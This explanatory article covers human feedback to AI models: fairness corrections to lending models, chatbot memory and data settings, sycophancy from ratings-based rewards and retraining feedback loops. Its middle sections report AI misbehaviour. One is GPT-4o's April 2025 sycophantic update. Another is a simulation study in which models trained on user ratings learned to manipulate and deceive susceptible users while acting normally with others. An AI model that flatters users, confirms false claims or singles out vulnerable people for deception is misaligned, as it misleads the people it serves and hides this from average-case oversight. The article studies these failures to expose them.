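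| | First experiment: original | First experiment: with "unfair" marks | Second experiment: original | Second experiment: with "unfair" marks | Second experiment: with marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Ratio by gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Ratio by marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Ratio by age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

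Accuracy fell slightly each time. The ratios improved a little in the first experiment, but in the second, using both marks and weights made all three worse. Results differed on other measures. In the first experiment, for example, the "unfair" marks narrowed the gap between marital groups in how often the model approved people who would repay, from 0.23 to 0.19. Taka and colleagues conclude that the approach can improve fairness, and their results support that for some measures and some groups. Strikingly, approval rates by age became less equal when participants could watch the figures.

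People's choices of what to change help explain this. In the first experiment, people most often changed the weight for owning a car, which 39 of them cut by an average of 63%. The 28 people who changed the weight for gender cut it by an average of 73%. But those who changed the weights for age and marital status raised them by averages of 63% and 134%, although both are legally protected characteristics. Asked what fairness meant in lending, 31 of the 66 people in the second experiment chose treating everyone the same, 25 chose not disproportionately disadvantaging protected groups, and nine chose treating similar people alike. Equal treatment of individuals can produce unequal approval rates, so some participants may have made the ratios worse by doing what they thought was fair.

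### Preference or bias

A recommendation service is working as intended when it stops suggesting subtitled films to a viewer who gives a thumbs-down to every one. The viewer is biased against them in the ordinary sense, but the service is meant to match the viewer's taste, and its recommendations affect nobody else. A loan officer's dislike of seasonal workers is different because later events can prove the officer wrong and because it harms the applicant.

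Many cases fall between these. When loan officers decide that a delayed salary counts as hardship, they are choosing a definition, which no later event can prove wrong, but their choice determines which borrowers get a quick answer. A chatbot that flatters its user's opinions, a fault known as sycophancy, may suit the user's taste and still mislead them about facts.

Fairness is the hardest case. Taka and colleagues point out that researchers have more than 20 fairness measures, which often conflict, and argue that the public should help decide what fairness means. They consider it unhelpful to ask whether a participant who marked a decision as unfair was judging its fairness or its correctness, because the distinction favours fair outcomes over fair procedures. On this view, a model that moves towards its users' idea of fairness has improved, even if it scores worse on a standard measure.

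The model predicted whether clients would have difficulty paying. When a participant marked a rejection as unfair, the researchers reversed its label and added it to the training data as an example of someone who should get a loan. The participant may only have meant that owning a car shouldn't count, but the new label meant that the client would have no difficulty paying. Nobody had claimed that, which may be one reason why accuracy fell.

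A lender could avoid this by correcting the labels only when an officer or applicant disputes a fact, such as whether someone repaid. If they object to a policy, such as how much risk to accept or whether car ownership should count, the lender can change the threshold or remove the feature, disclose the change, and leave the labels as a record of what happened.

Biechy and colleagues prove that a system sometimes cannot tell a user's preferences from their biases by watching what they choose. Suppose a user mistakes a quarter of all failures for successes. An option that works 60% of the time then seems to work 70% of the time (0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4), and one that works 20% of the time seems to work 40%. Now compare an unbiased user whose options really do work 70% and 40% of the time. If both users start with the same expectations and learn in the same way, they will show the same pattern of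 choices, so the system cannot tell from those choices which user is biased.

That proof covers misperceptions that stay the same whatever the user expects. For confirmation bias, which grows with the user's confidence, Biechy and colleagues propose a test in which the system makes the user's favourite option fail several times in a row and checks whether the user abandons it, as an unbiased user would. A user with a strong confirmation bias probably won't. A lender could try this with invented applications, though not with real ones. The test assumes that users care only about the successes the system measures. An officer who sticks with a failing setting may be ignoring the evidence, or may value something the lender forgot to measure.

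### Whose corrections should shape a shared model

A film service can avoid most of these disputes by giving each viewer a personal model, but a lender can't do the same for its loan officers because the outcome would depend on which officer received the application. In the experiment by Nakao and colleagues, models that followed individual participants had average ratios of foreigners' approval rate to citizens' of 0.91 in one half of the group and 0.63 in the other. If both kinds of model approved 70% of citizens, they would approve about 64% and 44% of foreigners, respectively.

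Pooling people's corrections reduces the influence of individual quirks but not of biases that most of them share, so the result depends on who is in the pool. Nakao and colleagues grouped their participants, most of whom lived in Europe, by broad measures of their countries' cultures. Pooled feedback from people in countries with a low tolerance for uncertainty raised the ratio for foreigners to 0.888, while feedback from three other groups left it just below 0.8. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), a study of attitudes towards algorithms for bail decisions, non-white participants rated "affirmative" algorithms, which aim to make up for past disadvantage, 0.79 points fairer than white participants did. The two groups' ratings of discriminatory algorithms did not differ significantly.

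Taka and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between participants' age, gender or ethnicity and their effect on two fairness measures. With only 58 participants, the study could easily have missed one. A lender that recruits a varied panel may get more varied opinions, but it can't predict anyone's corrections from their background.

Counting every correction equally also gives more say to people who submit more of them. If one officer submits 500 corrections and 20 colleagues submit ten each, that officer supplies 71% of the data. Averaging each person's corrections first would give all 21 officers an equal say, but an officer who had reviewed ten cases would then have as much influence as one who had reviewed 500. For questions of fact, it makes more sense to weight people by how often later events proved them right. Policy questions have no such record, so equal votes are easier to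 defend.

The lender's officers can correct the model every day, but rejected applicants, who are some of the people most affected, usually can't correct it at all. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), based on work with loan officers and data scientists at a bank, warns that such groups may also differ from each other in their values and in the information they need to judge fairness. Nakao and colleagues want the public to have a say in how lending models work, but not to be the sole judges of what is fair.

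In the first experiment by Taka and colleagues, about a quarter of participants made the approval ratio for gender worse, and the researchers worry that a malicious user could do so on purpose. A lender could discard feedback from anyone who makes the model less fair, but the researchers recognize that whether feedback counts as bad depends on the fairness measure. Someone who lowers the ratio for gender may have raised another measure, or may have been trying to treat everyone the same. A lender that filters users this way keeps only the feedback that fits the definition of fairness it has already chosen.

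## Corrections to chatbots and AI assistants

People correct chatbots in ordinary sentences, so one message can mix a fact, an instruction and a complaint. Suppose a loan officer asks an assistant for an applicant's debt-to-income ratio. Each month the applicant pays 900 on debts, earns 3,000 before tax and takes home 2,400. The assistant divides the payments by income before tax and answers 30%. The officer types "that figure is wrong, use the other method", and the assistant apologises, divides by take-home pay and answers 37.5%.

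The officer has both given an instruction and made a claim. Following the instruction does no harm, since the officer may want the other figure for various reasons. But if the lender's policy uses income before tax, the claim is false, and by apologizing, the assistant confirms the officer's mistaken belief.

### Where the correction goes

Each time an assistant replies, its model takes in the conversation so far, so the correction affects the rest of the conversation without changing the model's parameters. If the officer starts a new chat, the correction is no longer part of the input, and the assistant may go back to using income before tax.

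The correction can still carry over if the assistant saves it as a memory, a kind of stored instruction. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can save details that users ask it to remember or that it picks out as useful, and can also draw on past chats. Claude saves memories by topic during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Both systems add the saved text to the model's input, unlike the experiments in which researchers edited a model's parameters for each user.

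A saved correction can be too broad. For example, "use take-home pay" may be right for the loan that prompted it but wrong for a mortgage with different rules. A saved correction may also fail to affect later answers. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that OpenAI's own score for how well ChatGPT's memory follows users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026.

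The company may also train a model on the correction, depending on the type of account, its settings and whether the officer clicks a rating button. For personal accounts, the rules are in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where users can inspect and edit memories | Memory settings, though the summary may omit details | Memory settings, listed by topic | Memory summary in settings |
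| What deleting a chat does | May leave a memory saved from it | Leaves memories saved from it | Stops Gemini personalising answers from that chat |
| When the company may train on chats | "Improve the model for everyone" is on | The user allows it, or a safety review flags the chat | "Keep activity" is on |
| What sending feedback can add to the training data, even if the user has otherwise opted out | The whole conversation | The whole conversation, which Anthropic stores for up to five years | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
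| How to chat without creating memories | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

The feedback row is the most likely to surprise people. An officer who has opted out of training and then clicks thumbs-down may still send the applicant's financial details along with the complaint. Business accounts have stricter defaults, and OpenAI trains on their content only if the customer opts in. But Anthropic may train on chats from commercial accounts if users send feedback with the thumbs buttons.

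Deleting a correction from ChatGPT can take several steps. The user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any copies in files or connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original in place. ChatGPT may list the sources behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that the list can be incomplete. On Claude's business plans, corrections are harder to audit because Anthropic does not log the changes that individual employees make to their memories.

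The officer can't tell from these settings whether the company ever used the complaint about the ratio. The same is true of any correction that takes effect only when a model is retrained.

### How ratings and edits become training signals

A developer can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the reward signals in reinforcement learning. As OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A rating contains little information, since a thumbs-down on the 30% answer doesn't show whether the officer objected to the number, the method or the tone.

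An edit contains more. Suppose the officer rewrites a sentence in the assistant's draft report. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three ways to learn from the result:

- **As a target.** Training makes the edited text more likely as a response to the original request.
- **As a preference pair.** Training treats the edited text as better than the original and widens the gap between their probabilities.
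- **As a cost.** Training discourages responses that need a lot of editing, usually measured by how many words the user changed.

For preference pairs, they use a method called direct preference optimisation. If x is the request, y the original answer and y′ the edited one, the method estimates the chance that the user prefers y′ as

σ(β log [π(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x)] − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)])

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability before training, β is a setting, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the estimate is 50%. With β at 1, if training doubles the edited answer's probability and halves the original's, the estimate rises to 80%. Training adjusts the model to raise this estimate across all the edits.

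Using edited answers as training targets works well when users correct everything that is wrong. If the officer corrects the ratio but leaves a clumsy sentence around it, the model also learns to write the clumsy sentence. A preference pair avoids this because it treats the edited version only as better than the original. But the pairs need to cover the kinds of answer the model might give, or training can lead it to produce kinds that nobody has checked. Using the amount of editing as a penalty is most useful when a simple pattern predicts how much people will edit.

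Misra and colleagues tested targets and pairs, but not costs, on summaries and emails. Language models played the users, each with hidden preferences such as brevity or a question-and-answer format. Some users made thorough edits that covered all their preferences, while others made partial edits that covered only a few. The researchers then gave each trained model 200 new tasks with a thorough user. The table shows the average amount of editing still needed, relative to response length, so lower is better.

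| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Targets | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Targets and pairs together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

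On summaries, training on targets lost almost all its benefit when the edits were partial. Training on preference pairs worked better with partial edits, but with thorough edits it left the model worse than no training. Combining the two methods gave the best summaries by far, but barely helped with emails when the edits were partial. Switching between models according to how much the user was editing was never the best choice but always close to it.

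The theory behind these methods assumes that users are more likely to change a worse answer into a better one than the reverse. That assumption is reasonable for style, where the user decides what counts as better, but less safe for a debt ratio. If the officer replaces a correct 30% with 37.5%, all three methods will train the model towards the mistake. The developer will then see officers making fewer edits and may conclude that the model has improved.

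### How approval leads to sycophancy

Developers combine several reward signals, and the weight they give each one affects what the model learns. Suppose an assistant could answer the officer in two ways. It could explain that 30% is correct under the lender's policy, which scores 0.9 for accuracy and helpfulness and 0.5 for user approval. Or it could apologise and agree with the officer, which scores 0.6 for accuracy and helpfulness and 0.9 for user approval.

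| Weight on accuracy and helpfulness | Weight on approval | Reward for explaining | Reward for agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Training favours the explanation with the weights in the first row and the apology with those in the second. This can happen even if no user wants a false answer. The officer may believe that the explanation is wrong, or may simply find it annoying. Also, only people who choose to click give ratings, so selective correction can skew the ratings further.

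Something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when it had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

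In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had combined changes to how it used feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

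OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on those measures. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

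*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) had already reported a more extreme version of the problem in simulations. Language models trained on ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to single them out and behave normally with everyone else. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily have missed this. The simulated users may have been easier to exploit than real people, and the models are now old, but the experiment was early evidence that rewarding models for users' approval can be dangerous.

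### What agreeable assistants do to their users

A newer experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), tested whether people still give better ratings to less accurate assistants. It compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with different standing instructions. One version was instructed to put accuracy first and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. Two others were instructed to be agreeable, one mildly and one extremely, and a default version had no such instructions.

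All four versions did about equally well on neutral questions. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, the mildly agreeable version 44.7% and the extremely agreeable one 8.7%.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each talk with one of the versions about policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Making the assistant more agreeable than the default did not significantly improve the ratings, perhaps because the default was already agreeable. In tests where 50% would be neutral, the default sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time.

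A company that trained on these ratings would have little reason to choose the version that best resists pressure. But the experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Their instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to agree, so a warmer assistant might be able to disagree without losing approval.

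Agreeable answers can also make people more confident without making them better informed. Suppose a person is trying to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. They are 60% sure that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and think that otherwise it is "any even numbers". They tell an assistant their guess, and it offers 8-10-12 as another example. The assistant chose the example to fit the guess and would have done so whichever rule was true, so the person should still be 60% sure. If they overlook this and treat such a set as ten times as likely under the first rule, their odds will go from 1.5 to 15 and their confidence will rise to 94%.

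Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, proved a general version of this argument and tested it on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and got new examples from an assistant over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even.

| How the assistant chose examples | Participants who found the rule |
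|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the true rule, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% |

An ordinary chatbot helped people with the puzzle no more than one instructed to confirm their guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. The puzzle is unusually likely to mislead people because most first guesses are narrower than the true rule, so examples that fit the guess also fit the rule. Still, a loan officer who asks an assistant for cases that support a hunch about seasonal workers could be misled in the same way.

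People more commonly consult chatbots about personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic replies made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Batista and Griffiths cite Rathje and others, who found that short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. They conclude that sycophantic AI can raise the standard by which people judge friends and family, because it makes them feel understood without effort.

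The effects don't appear everywhere. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people changed their opinion ratings about 37% of the time, with no significant difference between versions, though their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the default. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with an assistant's feedback, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. Sycophancy probably matters most when people have no other way to find out they are wrong.

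### Memory and echo chambers

Many people worry that an assistant with a memory will learn its user's opinions and repeat them back. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, offers some of the best evidence on the effects of personalisation over several days. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire in another, and no personal information in the control group.

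People in the personalised groups clearly noticed the difference. But in all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful. These changes happened at about the same rate with or without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues attribute them mainly to repeated exposure. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the change could also have come from spending five days thinking and answering questions about relationships.

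After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group was. The group with conversation summaries had no earlier conversations to summarise at that point, so the chatbot's instructions to personalise may have put people off. In an exploratory analysis of the messages, the rate at which that group revealed personal details grew faster than in the other groups, but its members did not describe their conversations as more intimate.

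The study weakens the case for assuming that memory must be the cause when people grow attached to a chatbot. It didn't measure political or factual beliefs, so it can't show whether personalised assistants create echo chambers. Research on whether tailored messages are more persuasive is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite Hackenburg and others, who found that tailoring political arguments to individuals made only a small difference to how persuasive they were, and Matz and others, who found that messages tailored to people's personalities were significantly more persuasive.

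An assistant can echo a user's views without a memory, because users often state them in the conversation. In the number puzzle, the guesses that participants typed were enough. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Showing that personalisation creates echo chambers therefore requires comparing the same assistant with and without a memory, and measuring users' beliefs as well as their satisfaction. Turning memory off may be sensible for other reasons, but it won't stop an assistant from agreeing with what the user has just typed.

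### Correcting an assistant without hinting at the answer

The experiments on sycophancy tested questions and requests for feedback more than corrections, so advice on how to word a correction is partly inference from them.

The best-supported advice is to ask the assistant a question without stating one's own answer. Batista and Griffiths cite Wang and others, who added statements such as "I believe the answer is X" to questions. When X was wrong, models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. The officer could ask the assistant to calculate the ratio with each kind of income, then paste in the lender's policy and ask which figure the policy requires. This gives the assistant something to check without revealing which answer the officer expects.

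Hiding one's feelings about a piece of work also helps. Naveed and Fain asked for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user. The table shows how often, excluding ties, the remark made the feedback more positive, so 50% would mean no effect.

| Remark | Default version | Accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 95% | 65% |
| "I wrote" it | 80% | 64% |
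| "I did not write" it | 46% | 48% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2% | 7% |

Pretending to dislike a draft therefore won't produce a fair assessment, because the assistant will probably criticise it too harshly. Saying that someone else wrote it had the least effect, but leaving out any such remark is simpler.

Users can also ask for accuracy directly, for example by telling the assistant to keep its answer unless they give it new evidence. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, such instructions raised accuracy under pressure from 59.6% to 81.9%. But the researchers put them in the system prompt, where developers set an assistant's behaviour, and the same words might work less well in a user's message. The instructions also reduced the effect of "I really like" without removing it.

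The number puzzle results suggest that people should test a hunch on cases chosen without regard to it. The officer could draw a random sample from the lender's records and give it to the assistant, instead of asking for examples of seasonal workers who defaulted. Asking a chatbot to pick cases at random may not work as well, because the examples that helped participants came from a list the researchers had prepared.

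For a second opinion, the officer can open a new chat so that the input no longer includes the first answer or the complaint about it. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option also leaves out existing memories and custom instructions.

Sometimes the officer wants the assistant to apply a policy, not give an opinion. If the lender's policy uses take-home pay, "our policy uses take-home pay, so recalculate the ratio on that basis" is a better correction than "that figure is wrong". It gives the method and the reason, and if the assistant saves it to memory, a colleague or auditor could check it against the policy.

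## Retraining on decisions the model has already influenced

After a year with the tool, the lender wants to retrain its model. Most of the year's borrowers are still repaying, so the lender uses its officers' decisions as labels. But the officers saw the tool's recommendation before deciding. Wherever an officer accepted a wrong recommendation, the new model will learn the old model's mistake as if a person had independently confirmed it.

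Waiting for repayments wouldn't fully solve this, because the lender gets repayments only from applicants it approved with the tool's advice. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Ensign and others of the same effect in policing. If a city allocates its police only by how much crime they discover in each area, it will eventually send them all to whichever area had slightly more crime to begin with.

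### From the quality of advice to the quality of decisions

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) works out when such a feedback loop improves decisions and when it makes them worse. Its example is a healthcare company that trains a diagnostic model on doctors' diagnoses. Establishing the true diagnosis might take several specialists, so the company treats every doctor's diagnosis as correct. The company also judges the model by how well its predictions match those diagnoses, so it can't tell whether the doctors and the model are both improving or both getting worse.

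Let u be the quality of the model's answers, measured against the ground truth. For the lender, u could be the share of correct recommendations. People see these answers and then make decisions of quality h(u). Sühr and colleagues call h the "collaborative characteristic function". If h(u) is greater than u, people's decisions are better than the model's answers, and if it is smaller, they are worse.

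In the basic version of the theory, each new model copies the latest assisted decisions perfectly:

next model's quality = h(current model's quality)

The resulting series of qualities is the learning path. It ends at a stable point, h(u) = u, where people's decisions are exactly as good as the advice, so retraining no longer changes the quality of either.

If people never make the model's advice worse, whatever its quality, then quality never falls from one version to the next and reaches a stable point. Quality also reaches a stable point if people never improve on the advice, but in that case it can only fall or stay the same, so a stable loop can still be a bad one.

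People may also improve on some models and make others worse, so the result of retraining can depend on how accurate the first model is. Suppose loan officers' decisions are less accurate than the model's advice when the model is between 60% and 75% accurate, but more accurate when it is between 75% and 90%. With repeated retraining on their decisions, a model that started at 74% would decline towards 60%, while one that started at 76% would climb towards 90%. A lender that released an early version hoping to fix it through use could therefore end up with a much worse tool than one that waited for a slightly better model.

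### Two loops that look the same

Suppose the quality of officers' decisions with the tool is

h(u) = 0.46 + 0.5u

A model that is right in 72% of cases leads to decisions that are right in 82%. The next model copies those decisions, so it is right in 82% of cases, and officers using it are right in 87%. At another lender, the function is

h(u) = 0.35 + 0.5u

This lender starts with a much better model, which is right in 90% of cases, but its officers are right in only 80% when they use it.

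| Version | Improving loop: model | Improving loop: officers with the model | Declining loop: model | Declining loop: officers with the model | Gap in both loops (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 82% | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 2 | 82% | 87% | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| 3 | 87% | 89.5% | 75% | 72.5% | 2.5 |
| Long run | 92% | 92% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

When h(u) = a + bu, with b between 0 and 1, the stable point is a/(1 − b), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by b. Here b is 0.5, so each retraining halves the distance.

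Neither lender knows the right answers, so neither can see the accuracy figures, but both can see how often officers override the tool. In the simplest case, every override corrects an error in the improving loop and spoils a correct recommendation in the declining loop. Overrides then fall from 10 per 100 cases to 5 and then to 2.5 at both lenders, and a manager at either one could report that officers and the tool agree more with every version. If officers are right in 80% of cases on their own, the lender in the declining loop ends up ten percentage points less accurate than it would be without the tool.

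By the third version, one model is right in 87% of cases and the other in 75%. Checking each version on a few hundred cases with known answers would reveal this difference.

Real models don't copy people perfectly. If each new model in the improving loop is two percentage points less accurate than the decisions it learned from, the loop settles with the model at 88% accuracy and the officers at 90%. Imperfect copying can also help, because a model trained on many officers' decisions may average out their random mistakes and be more accurate than they were.

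### An experiment with knapsacks

To estimate h for a real task, Sühr and colleagues needed one where they knew the right answers, so they chose the knapsack problem. A person picks from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, to get the most valuable load within a weight limit. The problem is hard for people, but a program can find the best solution. The score is the value of the chosen items as a percentage of the best possible value.

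The researchers recruited 1,408 people in the UK and analysed the results of 1,289, after removing those who had reloaded the page or used the back button. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems. Some got no advice, and the rest each saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

People without advice averaged 90.9%. People advised by the worst model averaged 89.4%, which was far better than the model and not significantly different from working alone. Those advised by the best model averaged 92.6%. A 20-point improvement in the advice raised people's scores by only about three points.

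People improved on the five weaker models by up to 17.5 points, but on the best model by only 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. Sühr and colleagues therefore estimate a stable point near 92%, and conclude that a company could start with any of the weaker models and still reach it.

Participants sometimes submitted a worse solution than the model's, even though the screen showed the value of both. They followed better models more often, but when they didn't follow one, their own solution was more likely to be worse than the model's. Submitting the more valuable solution each time would have raised both their scores and the stable point. A loan officer can't do this, because the screen doesn't show which of two decisions is right.

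Paying people more for better answers made no difference when they had no advice. Separate groups received no bonus, or 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point they scored above 70%. The average score was 89.7% without a bonus and between 88.6% and 90% with one. Sühr and colleagues didn't vary the bonus for people who had advice, so the experiment doesn't directly show whether money would make people use advice more carefully.

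The experiment also did not retrain any model on participants' answers. Sühr and colleagues trained all six models on optimal solutions instead, because repeated rounds of training and testing would have cost too much. They then joined the six results with straight lines to infer where retraining would lead. Models trained on people's answers might make different mistakes, which people might find harder to spot. The stable point also depends on the measure of quality. When the researchers counted only perfect solutions, people improved significantly on all six models, and no stable point appeared in the range they tested.

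### How a model changes its users

The theory treats h as fixed, but people who use a model for long enough may start to judge cases differently. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people that tested this.

In one experiment, 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants then judged 300 sets each. After each judgment, they saw the network's answer and decided whether to change their own. Their initial answers went from 50% "more sad" at the start to 61% in the last block of trials.

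The network had amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When trained on accurate labels with a three-point lean towards "sad", it reproduced that lean. When trained on random labels with the same lean, it answered "sad" every time, since nothing else in the data helped it predict the labels. If a lender's officers often disagree about similar applicants, a model trained on their decisions could amplify a slight shared prejudice in the same way.

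A chain made up only of people did not amplify the bias. Participants who had studied other people's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, and a further group who saw those participants' answers didn't drift. Participants' bias also rose less, to 55% instead of 61%, when they believed that the network's answers came from another person.

Good advice can spread in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of dots were moving to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, the errors in their own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. A biased algorithm pulled their estimates to the right. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people believed the biased one had influenced them less.

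The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results were white men. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these images and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the people whom the first had influenced, and they don't know how long the effects last. But the drift in people's first answers complicates the common safeguard of having officers record a view before they see the tool's prediction. Although this stops officers from simply copying the prediction, after a year of using the tool an officer's first view may already contain some of the tool's bias.

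### When a prediction changes what happens

The right answer to a knapsack problem or a diagnosis stays the same whatever the model suggests, but in other settings a prediction changes the outcome. Researchers call this performative prediction, a term from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can become wrong when drivers crowd onto the recommended route.

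A credit score can have the opposite effect. Suppose the lender charges more interest to applicants with a higher predicted risk, and the extra interest makes some of them default. For one group of applicants, the default rate is

default rate = 5% + 0.5 × predicted risk

If the model predicts a 20% default risk for a group of borrowers, 15% of them default. After retraining, it predicts 15%, and 12.5% default. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 10%, and 10% default. A test on new applicants would show that the model is accurate for this group, although half of the defaults result from its own predictions. The model is now performatively stable, which *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as staying unchanged when its owner deploys it and retrains it on the resulting data.

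Retraining converges in this example because each extra point of predicted risk adds only half a point of defaults. If it added more than one point, the predictions would move further from any stable value with each round. Hardt proves that penalizing large predictions can prevent this, however strongly the predictions reinforce themselves, as long as the outcome also depends at least slightly on something other than the model. Even if an item's position in a ranking accounts for 90% of what makes people click on it and its quality for only 10%, suitably controlled retraining will eventually rank items by quality.

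But this recovers only the order of the cases, not accurate numbers, and the order is reliable only if the model affects every case equally. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same underlying 5% risk but copes better with high interest, so that each point of predicted risk raises their default rate by only 0.2 points. Their predicted risk settles at 6.25%, compared with 10% for the first group. The lender would conclude that the first group has a higher underlying risk, when the groups differ only in how they respond to interest rates.

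*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that a stable model may not exist when people act on a prediction only if it crosses a threshold. Suppose the lender assigns a debt adviser to any group with a predicted default risk above 20%. In one group, 15% default with an adviser and 25% default without one. The model predicts 25%, so the lender sends an adviser and 15% default. The retrained model predicts 15%, so the lender withdraws the adviser and 25% default. Each version is wrong about the year in which the lender uses it, and more retraining repeats the cycle.

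### When the records confirm the model's mistakes

In medicine, a model's wrong prediction can cause the outcome that makes it look correct. Adam and colleagues consider a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If it wrongly flags a patient as terminally ill, doctors may switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient may die as a result. The hospital then records a death that matches the prediction. Retraining on such records makes the model more confident in its mistakes, an effect the researchers call error amplification.

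Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with full treatment. If the model flags 20% of those 900 and every flagged patient dies, the records contain 180 extra deaths. Anyone who checks the model's predictions against the records will count all 180 as correct predictions. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing doctors its predictions, can't reveal the problem either, because the predictions don't influence anyone.

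Adam and colleagues simulated yearly retraining on about 31,000 hospital records, assuming in most runs that every false alarm became a recorded death. This is a worst case, with no doctor to question the model. The damage depended heavily on choices that developers make:

- **The threshold.** The setting with the best initial F1 score wrongly flagged 19% of patients who would survive. A setting that flagged 9% gave a better model in the long run.
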